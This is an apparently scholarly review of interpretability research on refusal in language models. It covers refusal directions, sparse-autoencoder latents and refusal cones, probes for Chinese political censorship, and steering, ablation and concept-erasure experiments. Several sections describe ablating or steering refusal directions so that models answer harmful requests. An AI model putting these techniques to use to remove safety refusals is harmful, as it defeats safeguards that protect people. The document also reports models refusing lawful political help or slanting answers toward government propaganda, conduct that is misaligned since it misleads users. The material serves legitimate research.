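Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain the steering results. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. The highest-scoring latents overlapped heavily between the 11 sets, and a smaller number belonged to only one or a few sets. They propose that each refusal direction combines a core of shared latents with some more specific ones. Steering along any of these directions would then activate the core and cause a refusal, while the specific latents would affect the refusal's style.

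Steering did change the style of Gemma's refusals. When steered along the humanizing direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma answered that it was "not capable of stealing money". On 25 harmful prompts, all of its refusals under that direction cited its limits as an AI, while its refusals under most of the safety directions mainly cited harm or ethics. The effect was weaker in the other models, and Qwen still gave mostly safety refusals under the humanizing direction.

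In Gemma, steering along the average of the top ten latents for a set raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, as the original directions had. Joad and colleagues write that random latents had much weaker and less regular effects, but they give no figures. They also don't report results for random directions in activation space. Such results would be especially useful at high steering strengths, where almost any large change to the activations might disrupt a model.

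The size of the core is also uncertain. The study counts 893 latents that appear in the top 1,000 for all 11 sets at layer 20 of Gemma, which is impossible because two of the lists have only 767 latents in common. Even the corrected overlap may overstate what the sets share. Only about 91 latents are active at once in an autoencoder of this size at that layer, so a list of 1,000 could include many that almost never fire. If those latents tie at a score of zero, a sorting program may put the same ones in every list.

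Some of the shared latents also lack a clear common meaning. GPT-4 labelled latent 7137 "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime, but labelled it as requests to translate or transcribe attached media on unsupported prompts. The latent may respond to something these prompts share, such as a demand that the model cannot or will not meet. It would then be a plausible refusal latent but a poor detector of sensitive topics.

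### Refusal cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions using gradient descent instead of averaging over prompts. They wanted adding more of the direction to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

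They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call refusal cones. With N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another, the cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ zero or positive and at least one above zero

In two dimensions, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) both cause refusal, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which points partly opposite to the second refusal direction.

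Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions failed to stop refusals, especially in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance fell substantially beyond four dimensions.

Orthogonal directions may still affect one another. Ablating one doesn't change the activation's component along the other at that layer, but later layers compute from the altered activation and may write less along the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either the difference-in-means direction or a second refusal direction orthogonal to it reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

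Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. This is a stricter condition than low cosine similarity between the directions. A search found several directions that nearly met it and still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more of them together stopped more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This is better evidence for several mechanisms than low cosines alone, because the separate interventions had a cumulative effect.

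However, all these directions were trained on the same target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues created by intervening with the ordinary difference-in-means direction. The search could therefore find different ways to produce those replies, but not different kinds of refusal. The search also required the effect to increase with dose, but as with other dose-response curves, this doesn't settle whether the signal is graded.

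The number of dimensions may depend on how developers train a model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) provides evidence that training on refusals that begin with the same few words can lead to a nearly one-dimensional representation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, adapted the cone method and found that refusal across languages was effectively one-dimensional. A cone found in one model therefore isn't evidence of how models in general represent refusal.

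### One opening, different wording

Different directions may produce similar behaviour because they make the same opening words more likely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied factual questions that small models should decline because they don't know the answer. It found three refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one with a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder latent, and one by optimising a direction to produce refusal openings. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each could make most wrong answers begin with a refusal opening such as "As of". Only about a third of those replies became refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing any activations produced refusals at about the same rate.

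The single knob that Joad and colleagues found could arise in the same way, although they steered throughout the reply and not just before it. Kazei's controls also show why comparisons with random directions matter: at moderate doses, random directions of the same length had no comparable effect on Qwen, but at a very large dose one of them partly disrupted its refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined whether steering can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision. They found two directions in Gemma-2-9B that distinguish prompts from ordinary questions, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model's hidden instructions. The cosine between them is 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. The exact angle is not very reliable because it was estimated from only ten prompts per category in 3,584 dimensions.

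They steered with the corresponding difference-in-means directions. They added the harmful-content direction while Gemma was declining to discuss its instructions, and counted safety phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" in its replies.

| Dose | Mean safety phrases per 100 tokens | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 3.07 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 | 7.62 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 9.44 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 | 11.32 |

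Random directions of the same size gave averages of only 1.13 to 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80 percent throughout. Without steering, Gemma answered a request for its safety guidelines by introducing itself as an AI assistant. At the highest steering strength, it declined to provide anything that "could be used to harm others".

Here the rate of safety phrases changes by degree while the decision stays the same. At a dose of 1.0, half of the replies had between 5.8 and 9.3 safety phrases per 100 tokens, so the intermediate average at this dose isn't just a mixture of unchanged and fully changed replies. The experiment covered only ten prompts and varied the dose rather than the sensitivity of the questions. Its list of safety phrases also includes stock refusals such as "I cannot provide".

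The effect was much weaker in reverse. On harmful prompts, adding the hidden-instructions direction raised the rate of phrases such as "as a language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful-content direction carries information about the language of the refusal, while the hidden-instructions direction mainly identifies the type of question.

Removing the 250 latents most associated with harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals about hidden instructions at 100 percent. Removing the 250 most associated with hidden instructions cut refusals about those instructions to 35 percent, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95 percent. The drop in refusals about hidden instructions mostly reflects a change in wording, because Gemma tended to deflect those questions and rarely revealed more. Removing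 the harmful-content latents did make replies to harmful requests more compliant, so at least some of the latents affect the decision for one category and not the other.

### Topic features upstream of refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the latents that cause refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first selected latents whose directions were close to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each one mattered by approximating the effect of changing its value on a harmful prompt to its value under an intervention that stops refusal.

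7 latents in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in the lists of important latents for all seven categories of harm. Reversing these common latents stopped refusals more effectively than reversing the category-specific ones, even within the category those latents were specific to. Yeo and colleagues interpret the common latents as refusal features and the others as features for particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

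To test whether the harm features activate the refusal features, the researchers reversed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. Refusal feature activity fell by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Reversing 100 times as many random latents reduced it by only 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. The results support the idea that specific judgements of harm activate a shared refusal signal. But the researchers classified latents by whether they were common to all seven categories, so a general harm feature could have been counted as a refusal feature.

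Disguised requests offer a hint that models represent sensitivity by degree. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests in innocent-looking wording with explicit versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked, Gemma's refusal features were 73 percent less active than for the explicit version. When Gemma still refused, they were only 18 percent less active. The figures for Llama were 40 and 10 percent. This fits a graded signal with a threshold, where a small drop doesn't change the decision. The evidence is weak because the small average drop could also come from a few prompts with large drops and many with none.

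In a smaller study, the forum post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Daniel and Andy traced individual topics back to earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B. They took the projection of the layer 15 activations onto the model's refusal direction and calculated its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change at layer 5 would increase the projection fastest. They treated latents whose directions aligned with it as candidates for causing refusal.

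They examined three harmless prompts that Gemma normally answers, and steered along the candidate latents on the prompt tokens only.

| Prompt | Example of an upstream latent | Response when steered |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content | Refuses to generate sexually explicit content |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Infectious disease | Refuses, citing a dangerous pathogen |
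| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam | Refuses to explain how to scam people |

For the hugging prompt, the latents that pushed most strongly against refusal included those for social gestures, farewells and greetings. The refusal reading therefore seems to depend on competing interpretations of a request, not just on whether an alarming topic is present.

The refusal text is weaker evidence than the gradients. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the model may generate a reason only after the refusal is already determined. Adding a disease concept to a prompt will also naturally lead the model to write about disease. There were only three prompts, all handmade to be close to the point of refusal.

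Two other studies partly support topic-specific inputs. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared small sets of weights that produce refusal in different domains. In Qwen3, hate and crime shared many weights, as did medicine and law, but the overlap between these pairs was much smaller. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that MLPs write towards the refusal direction for both harmful and harmless prompts, while some attention heads do so mainly for harmful ones. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, found that MLPs wrote most of the additional refusal for harmful prompts. These last two findings may not conflict, because one concerns alignment with a direction and the other concerns the effect on refusal words. Either way, attention seems to carry much of the information about content.

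### Prospects for a general "sensitive topic" feature

None of these studies found a latent that responds to sensitive topics in general. The best evidence for something shared is about refusal itself, and Joad and colleagues found that it extends to requests that are merely incomplete or impossible. The features upstream of refusal represent narrower subjects, such as disease, fraud or sex.

A general feature could still exist. The searches started from refusal, so they would probably miss a latent that makes a model more careful with a historian's question about gas casualties without bringing it close to refusing. Finding one would require prompts on delicate subjects that the model answers, matched with ordinary prompts of the same form.

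A graded refusal reading would not prove that the model has a general feature for degree of sensitivity. Suppose that latents for disease, death and secrecy are each either on or off, and each adds 1 to the refusal reading when on. Prompts could then have readings of 0, 1, 2 or 3 even though no part of the model represents sensitivity by degree. With dozens of latents and different weights, the reading would look almost continuous. Alternatively, each topic could have its own graded latent, with no general one. In all these cases, a monitor that reads only the refusal direction might detect that a model is close to refusing, but it would need the upstream latents to identify which subject is responsible.

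## Political sensitivity in Chinese and Western models

Researchers can search more directly for a general "sensitive topic" feature by studying Chinese political censorship, because some Chinese models avoid factual questions that other models answer. Frank tested nine open models from five companies on questions like these and concluded that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity.

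### A probe that works on unseen topics

Frank used 24 sensitive prompts on six topics: Tiananmen Square, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. Each prompt had as its control a similar factual question on a subject unrelated to the Party. Linear probes separated the two sets perfectly in all nine models, at every layer tested. But probes in Qwen3-8B also perfectly separated food from technology and science from history, and they fitted shuffled labels just as well, so the perfect scores are not evidence that the models represent political sensitivity.

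In the more demanding held-out-topic test, average accuracy on the left-out topics across eight models ranged from 93.8 percent in DeepSeek-R1-7B to 100 percent in three models. Shuffled labels scored about 50 percent, but that result comes from an easier version of the test that mixed the topics, where the true labels scored 73 to 100 percent. A follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), reports that shuffled labels also fall to chance when the test leaves out whole topics.

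The accuracies look more precise than they are. Frank gives test sets of 2 to 8 prompts, but these add up to 24 prompts instead of 48. Two models also scored 94 percent on Tiananmen, which is impossible with 8 prompts but equals 15 out of 16. The test sets were therefore probably twice the stated size. If so, each model made between zero and four mistakes, which accounts for the whole range from 93.8 to 100 percent. Frank suggests that reasoning training sharpened the concept in GLM-Z1, which scored 100 percent against 94.8 percent for GLM-4, but that difference is about four prompts.

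Frank also chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Accuracy was still 96.7 percent in Qwen3-8B when averaged over a band of middle and late layers chosen in advance, but only 83.3 percent in Phi-4-mini and 78.8 percent in GLM-4.

### Sensitivity or Chinese politics

The test shows that the six topics share something, but this need not be sensitivity. A probe trained to tell bread, cheese and fruit from phones and cameras would probably also classify soup as food, even though none of these topics is sensitive. Frank ran the food-versus-technology comparison only on training prompts, so the study has no such comparison for the held-out-topic test.

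Because none of the controls concerned the Chinese Communist Party, a probe could score well by detecting Chinese politics. Two results fit this explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the probe classified Tiananmen and COVID perfectly by layer 3, early enough that names and other distinctive words might suffice. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, scored 99 percent at its best layer, although there is no obvious reason it would treat these topics as the Chinese models do.

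Two more sets of prompts could distinguish between the explanations. One would contain uncontroversial questions about Chinese politics, such as how many provinces the country has, and the other would contain questions about taboos elsewhere, such as insulting the monarchy in Thailand. A probe for political sensitivity should give low readings on the first set and high readings on the second, while a probe for Chinese politics should give the opposite.

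*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models without starting from a list of sensitive topics. It used crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn features from two models together, and found features for alignment with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. It also assembled 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how these features affect answers. Such features might represent a government's point of view rather than how sensitive a topic is.

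### The angle between politics and harm

If one signal covered every sensitive topic, the direction for political sensitivity should resemble the direction for harmful requests. Frank compared the two directions in five models, using the 24 political pairs and 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
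| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

In four of the five models, the cosine never exceeds 0.07, although it reaches −0.14 in Yi's early layers. This is good evidence against a large shared component, at least in Qwen3-8B. Noise in the estimates could hide a real similarity, but when Frank resampled the political prompts, the new directions for Qwen3-8B had cosines above 0.95 with the original one from layer 12 onwards. In Phi-4 these cosines were only 0.58 to 0.83, so its low values in the main comparison are less certain.

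GLM-4 seems to be an exception, with a cosine of 0.93 in its early layers, but that result depends on the prompts used to compute its political direction. When Frank used a broader set, with eight topics and wording from neutral to provocative, the cosine at layer 6 fell to 0.16 (95 percent interval −0.16 to 0.30).

These two numbers limit how similar the two political directions can be. A cosine of 0.93 is an angle of about 22 degrees, and 0.16 is about 81 degrees. If both comparisons used the same safety direction, the two political directions are at least 59 degrees apart, a cosine of at most 0.51. Two reasonable sets of politically sensitive prompts therefore gave quite different directions in the same model and layer, so it would be misleading to call either one GLM's political-sensitivity direction.

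### How eight pairs misled

Frank's first estimates of the safety direction used only eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and they differed from the estimates made with the larger set. Their cosine with the political direction was between 0.14 and 0.45 in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Yi, which would have meant that these models represent politics and harm in similar ways. In GLM's early layers, the cosine was −0.11 with the eight pairs and 0.93 with the larger set.

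Incidental features of the prompts, such as their length or phrasing, still have a large effect on an average over eight pairs. If these features vary independently from pair to pair, their effect shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so it is about a quarter as large with 120 pairs as with 8. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions.

The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, though. Frank also drew random subsets of eight from the larger collection, and for Yi the 95 percent interval of the resulting cosines was only 0.10 wide. Since the full collection gives 0.06, such a draw would be extremely unlikely to produce 0.83. The original eight pairs must therefore have differed in kind from the larger collection. They covered cybersecurity, violence and social engineering, and the larger collection added fraud, drugs, misinformation and requests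 from HarmBench. More prompts of the original kind might have produced a stable estimate of the wrong direction.

### Removing the political direction

Frank also ablated the political direction to see whether it affects behaviour. The strongest result was in Qwen3-8B, where ablating a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone cut refusals of Tiananmen questions from about 100 percent to zero. Ablating a direction computed from all eight topics in the broader set had a much smaller effect, lowering refusals on 72 prompts from 17 (23.6 percent) to about 13 (about 18.4 percent). Ablating unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed the number of refusals by at most two.

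Frank nevertheless writes that ablating the political direction eliminates refusal entirely in every model. That claim fits the Tiananmen experiment, but it can't also be true of the general direction in Qwen3-8B. The other models had few refusals to eliminate. Without any intervention, GLM-4 refused 5 of 48 prompts, Phi-4-mini refused 3, and DeepSeek-R1 refused 2.

Half of the eight test prompts in the Tiananmen experiment were also used to choose the ablation strength, which weakens the result. Frank repeated the experiment with separate prompts and reports that ablation eliminated refusals at every layer. But Qwen3-8B refused none of the new test prompts before ablation, so there were no refusals to eliminate. After ablation at two of the layers, it refused one prompt.

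The answers suggest that the Tiananmen direction represents the topic more than its sensitivity. After political ablation at various strengths, 39 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor, and another 20 percent gave a wrong date. Frank concludes that the direction is entangled with factual knowledge. This is expected from a difference in means between Tiananmen prompts and other prompts, since they differ most obviously in subject. Ablation could therefore prevent refusals by keeping the model from recognizing that the question is about Tiananmen.

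The other three models retained their factual knowledge, but their answers improved only slightly. Human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before political ablation and 17 after it, while evasive answers fell from 6 to 4. Ablating the safety direction had a similar overall effect. Without ablation, 20 answers were at least partly factual, compared with 24 after political ablation or 25 after safety ablation.

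Frank also reports that ablating the safety direction removed political censorship in Qwen3-8B, even though that direction has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the political direction. Political and harmful topics could have separate representations that feed into one refusal mechanism, like the different harms that Zhao and colleagues studied. However, the detailed results are less clear, because 35 percent of answers after safety ablation were still refusals and 23 percent were evasions.

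### Recognising a topic without refusing it

Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, shows that a model can recognise a sensitive topic without responding cautiously. Probes separate political prompts from controls in Yi too, but Yi refused none of the political prompts in English and 6.2 percent in Chinese. Frank interprets this as detection without routing, where routing is the learned link from recognising a topic to responding in a particular way.

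Yi almost never refuses, but the information is still present in the model. Yi may still be censored, because models can slant an answer instead of refusing. Frank had people review four other models' answers to 16 political prompts in Chinese. Each model answered every prompt twice, once normally and once with an unrelated direction ablated. The ablation made no overall difference. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because an answer may belong to several categories.

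| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

GLM-4 refused most often of the four models but gave by far the most accurate answers, so refusals alone are a poor measure of censorship. They are also a poor measure of how the Qwen family changed. Qwen3-8B refused 25 percent of the Chinese-language political prompts in April 2025, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none in February 2026, but the average slant towards the government's position rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5 on a five-point scale. The slant scores are uncertain because an AI judge assigned them, and in another of Frank's tests a human agreed with the same judge on only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled evasive. Even so, a monitor that detected only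 when a model was about to refuse would clearly miss much of these models' political caution.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other prompts but failed on sensitive Chinese topics, where the two versions differed most. This suggests that post-training changed how the model processes those topics, although it can't show whether the developers intended the change.

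### Refusal by topic and refusal by intensity

Frank's broader set comes close to a graded scale of wording. Its 32 prompts cover eight topics, each at four levels: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. Each prompt also has a Western parallel. For example, the Tiananmen prompts are matched with prompts about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, where soldiers killed four students.

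According to Frank, Chinese models refuse by topic and won't answer even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Their refusals look categorical, whereas Phi-4's look graded because it refuses only accusatory and provocative prompts, such as one that calls Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator.

The evidence for this contrast is thin, and Frank gives no refusal rates by level. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of the 32 English prompts (12.5 percent), which is consistent with refusing all four Tiananmen prompts and nothing else. Several other Chinese models refused none of the English prompts. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed answers even to provocative questions about Tiananmen, but refused 18.8 percent of the Chinese-language prompts. "Chinese models" is therefore too broad a label for the first pattern.

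The result for Phi-4 may have a simpler explanation. Phi-4 refused none of the 32 English prompts and 18.8 percent of the Chinese ones, but the Chinese set contained only accusatory and provocative prompts. If the refusals Frank describes come from that set, the test included no mild prompts in Chinese, the language in which Phi-4 refused.

Even if the contrast is real, both patterns could come from a graded reading with a threshold. In Qwen3-8B, a neutral question about Tiananmen might already be above the threshold, so harsher wording would raise the reading without changing the response. In Phi-4, the same question might start far below the threshold, so only provocative wording would raise the reading enough to cross it. Distinguishing this from a switch requires the readings at all four levels.

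Frank's follow-up used 120 pairs of prompts in 15 political categories. Qwen3-8B refused 9 of the sensitive prompts, including all 8 about Tiananmen. Adding the political direction produced refusals in other categories, at different doses. Hard refusal in this model seems to depend mostly on one topic, so a study that uses Tiananmen to represent political sensitivity in general may be studying an exception.

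The follow-up also reports that the same keyword gets different readings at layer 16 depending on how the prompt frames it. The keyword alone therefore doesn't determine the signal, which could be graded, but the study did not compare the readings with ratings of how sensitive the prompts were. It also concludes that the model's response depends on more than whether one reading passes a threshold.

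An attention head at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B may be part of the mechanism. It concentrates on the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and on punctuation in controls. Disabling it weakened the push towards refusal from five of six later heads. The head's own effect was small, though. Replacing its activation with the one from the matched control closed only about 1.1 percent of the gap between sensitive and control prompts in how readily the model produced the control's answer.

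### What the request asks for, and where

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguished several meanings of "politically sensitive" in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Their September 2026 audit tested ten models, including four Chinese and four American commercial models, on 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests covered 18 policy issues, such as pensions and online speech.

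The requests varied in three ways. They were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. They either supported or opposed the government. They were also for help either with expressing an opinion alone, for example in a newspaper article, or with organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike. Political scientists call the potential to organise people collective-action potential, and research on social media in China has found that censors suppress posts with this potential more consistently than criticism.

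The table gives the share of the English requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Foreign country | Fictional place | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 59.7% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 15.0% |

Location has a large effect that is hard to explain by wording, since the fictional cities gave nearly the same result as the foreign ones. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, offered a framework for organising a petition in Canada but declined to help with the same petition in China.

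Organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by 27.1 percentage points, while opposing the government raised them by 15.0. The models refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 41.7 percent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. For non-political activities, such as a charity book drive, organising raised refusals by only about 8 points. Neither criticism of the government nor organising alone therefore explains the refusals.

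Refusal rates that respond to several properties at once look like the product of a graded score. Liu and colleagues fitted a model of the log-odds of refusal that can be written approximately as

log-odds = baseline + 5.2 (set in China) + 3.2 (organising) + 2.0 (opposing) − 0.9 (organising and opposing)

where each term counts only if the request has that property, and the baseline differs by model and issue. Suppose the baseline is −4, which gives a 2 percent chance of refusal for a mild request set abroad. Organising raises the chance to 31 percent. Moving the mild request to China raises it to 77 percent, and doing both raises it to 99 percent. The invented refusal rule had the same form.

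The fit is only suggestive, because a logistic model imposes this form on any data. Separate detectors for China, organising and opposition, each on or off, could produce the same refusal rates. The estimate for China is also very imprecise, since the models refused nearly everything in some groups of prompts and almost nothing in others. The audit tested only two levels of organising, so it can't show what happens between them. Adding intermediate requests, such as one to invite three neighbours to a meeting or to forward someone else's petition, would help.

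Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models often fail to act on distinctions they can make. They asked the models in Chinese to classify the same requests by whether they involved organising. Three of the four models never refused to classify a request, and together they correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the political criticism as not involving organising. Yet they refused 20.6 percent of the requests they had labelled this way. The labels were given in Chinese and the refusals in English, so language might explain part of this discrepancy.

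The fourth model, Doubao, refused 61 of 72 times when asked to classify requests about organising in China. It almost never refused to classify other requests. The topic alone seems to be enough for a refusal here, even when the model is asked only for a label.

Language also changes the form of caution. The Chinese models gave partial or heavily qualified help in 2 percent of their political answers in English and 23 percent in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 percentage points in English to 18 in Chinese, or to 32 if partial answers count as refusals. The effect of organising hardly changed between languages. A threshold measured in one language may therefore not apply in another, even for the same model.

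### Western models and requests about China

The American models also refused more when a request concerned China. The published rates imply that they refused roughly 45 percent of requests to organise people in China and almost no other requests. Frank found that Western frontier models treated Chinese topics and their Western parallels alike, but Frank mostly asked about events, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political action, so the two findings are compatible.

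Requests about other repressive countries may have a similar effect. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked models for politically critical flyers and poems. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of those about countries with restrictive ones. The higher rate might come from caution about users being arrested, or from a local taboo absorbed from the training data. Refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations, which would imply quite different internal signals, one about danger and the other about politics.

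Differences between developers are also less stable than differences between prompts. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally severe non-political ones and found that the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for politics. But randomly reassigning the eight models to the two countries often produced a difference that large (p = 0.243), and the difference disappeared when they excluded two permissive American models. In Frank's survey of 46 models, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics at a rate 88 points higher than Western parallels when tested with 8 prompts, but the difference was 9 points with 32 prompts.

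### Erasing the concept of politics

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to remove all politics from the activations. Their dataset, PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts), contains 3,600 blunt requests. Half come from tweets that governments or the platform had removed, and half are prompts on Chinese taboos adapted to fit several countries. One example is a request for ways to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums.

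The erasure method, LEACE, edits activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept. Yadav and colleagues fitted it on 150 prompts from PSP and 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos. Because both sets are sensitive, the edit should remove what is specifically political and leave any general sensitivity signal in place.

Refusals fell from 63.06 to 14.89 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.95 to 9.36 percent in OLMo 7B. If the models were otherwise intact, this would mean that Llama's refusals depend heavily on political content and that any remaining sensitivity is usually too weak to cause them. It would be some of the best evidence against a general signal strong enough to control refusal by itself.

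It's doubtful, however, that the erasure left the models intact. The refusal rate leaves out irrelevant or nonsensical replies, and Yadav and colleagues don't report how many there were after the erasure. After the same procedure, the guard model LlamaGuard 3 failed on every prompt. The study also didn't erase an unrelated concept as a control, and it tested the method on only two small chat models. The fall in the refusal rate from 63 to 15 percent could therefore partly reflect damage to the models.

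Yadav and colleagues also disguised the political intent by asking only whether a model could answer questions about a prompt's topics. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37.4 to 7.0 percent, and Qwen 2.5 32B's from 38.7 to 4.8 percent. The topic alone was usually not enough to make these models refuse. Llama 3.1 8B's reported rate fell to 26.7 percent, but that calculation excludes the 87 percent of its replies that were failures, so it refused only about 3.5 percent of all disguised prompts.

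### Controversy in GPT-2

A separate question is whether a model has a signal for controversy before anyone trains it to be careful. A small experiment on GPT-2, an early model without chat training, used 20 prompts such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is", with five each for political controversies, moral controversies, neutral abstract things and neutral concrete things.

The raw activations were almost identical because all the prompts ended in the same way. Subtracting the average activation revealed some grouping in the last layer, but mainly into abstract social subjects and concrete physical ones. Controversial subjects did not form a group of their own.

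This fits the idea that chat training creates or strengthens a signal for controversy, but it is very weak evidence. Five prompts per group are too few, the prompts differed in token count, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the other models here. The experiment also compared whole activations, which would show only the largest differences between prompts. A weaker controversy signal could be present along a single direction, and finding it would require a probe tested on subjects left out of its training data.

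## Steering refusals on political topics

Frank found almost no overlap between the political and safety directions in most models, so it should be possible to change a model's political caution without changing its caution about harm. Steering can test this, because if both kinds of caution depend on one signal, steering that stops political refusals should also stop refusals of harmful requests.

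A single success doesn't settle the question, though, because prompts can share a signal and still lie at different distances from the threshold. Suppose that under the invented refusal rule, with its threshold of 2.5, political prompts have a reading of 3.5 and harmful ones 5.0 on the same scale. The model refuses nearly all of both. A push of −1.5 lowers the readings to 2.0 and 3.5. The model then refuses 12 percent of the political prompts and 98 percent of the harmful ones, so the push looks selective even though there is only one signal.

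### Weighting prompts by their probability of refusal

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave each prompt a refusal score instead of a yes-or-no label. They sampled five openings of 15 tokens from the model and compared them with lists of phrases. An opening scored 1 for a full refusal such as "I cannot", 0.5 for a partial one such as "I'm not qualified to", −1 for compliance such as "Sure", and −0.5 if nothing matched. A mixture of refusal and compliance scored 0. The score for the prompt is

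refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

where f(s) is the score of opening s and p(s | x) is its probability. With two possible openings, a refusal with probability 0.7 and a compliance with probability 0.3, the prompt would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Cyberey and Evans set aside the prompts with scores near zero and used their average activation, h₀, as the origin. For the refused prompts, they calculated

r = Σ refusal(x)(h − h₀) / Σ refusal(x)

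so a prompt with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. They did the same for the answered prompts, scaled both averages to length 1 and subtracted one from the other.

The weighting reduces the influence of uncertain prompts, but it doesn't train the direction to rank them correctly. The scores also measure degree imperfectly. As written, the formula doesn't rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1, so a prompt that a model always refuses in varied words scores lower than one it always refuses with the same phrase.

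In eight chat models of up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the readings and the refusal scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Like high rank correlations, correlations this high could come from either a graded signal or two separate groups of readings.

To steer a model, Cyberey and Evans replaced each token's reading with a multiple λ of the reading expected for a fully refused prompt. Setting λ to 1 should therefore produce refusal, −1 should produce compliance, and 0 should favor neither. The table shows the average probability of refusal that a guard model assigned to the replies of five of the eight models.

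| Model | Harmful requests, unsteered | Harmful requests, λ = −1 | Everyday requests, unsteered | Everyday requests, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

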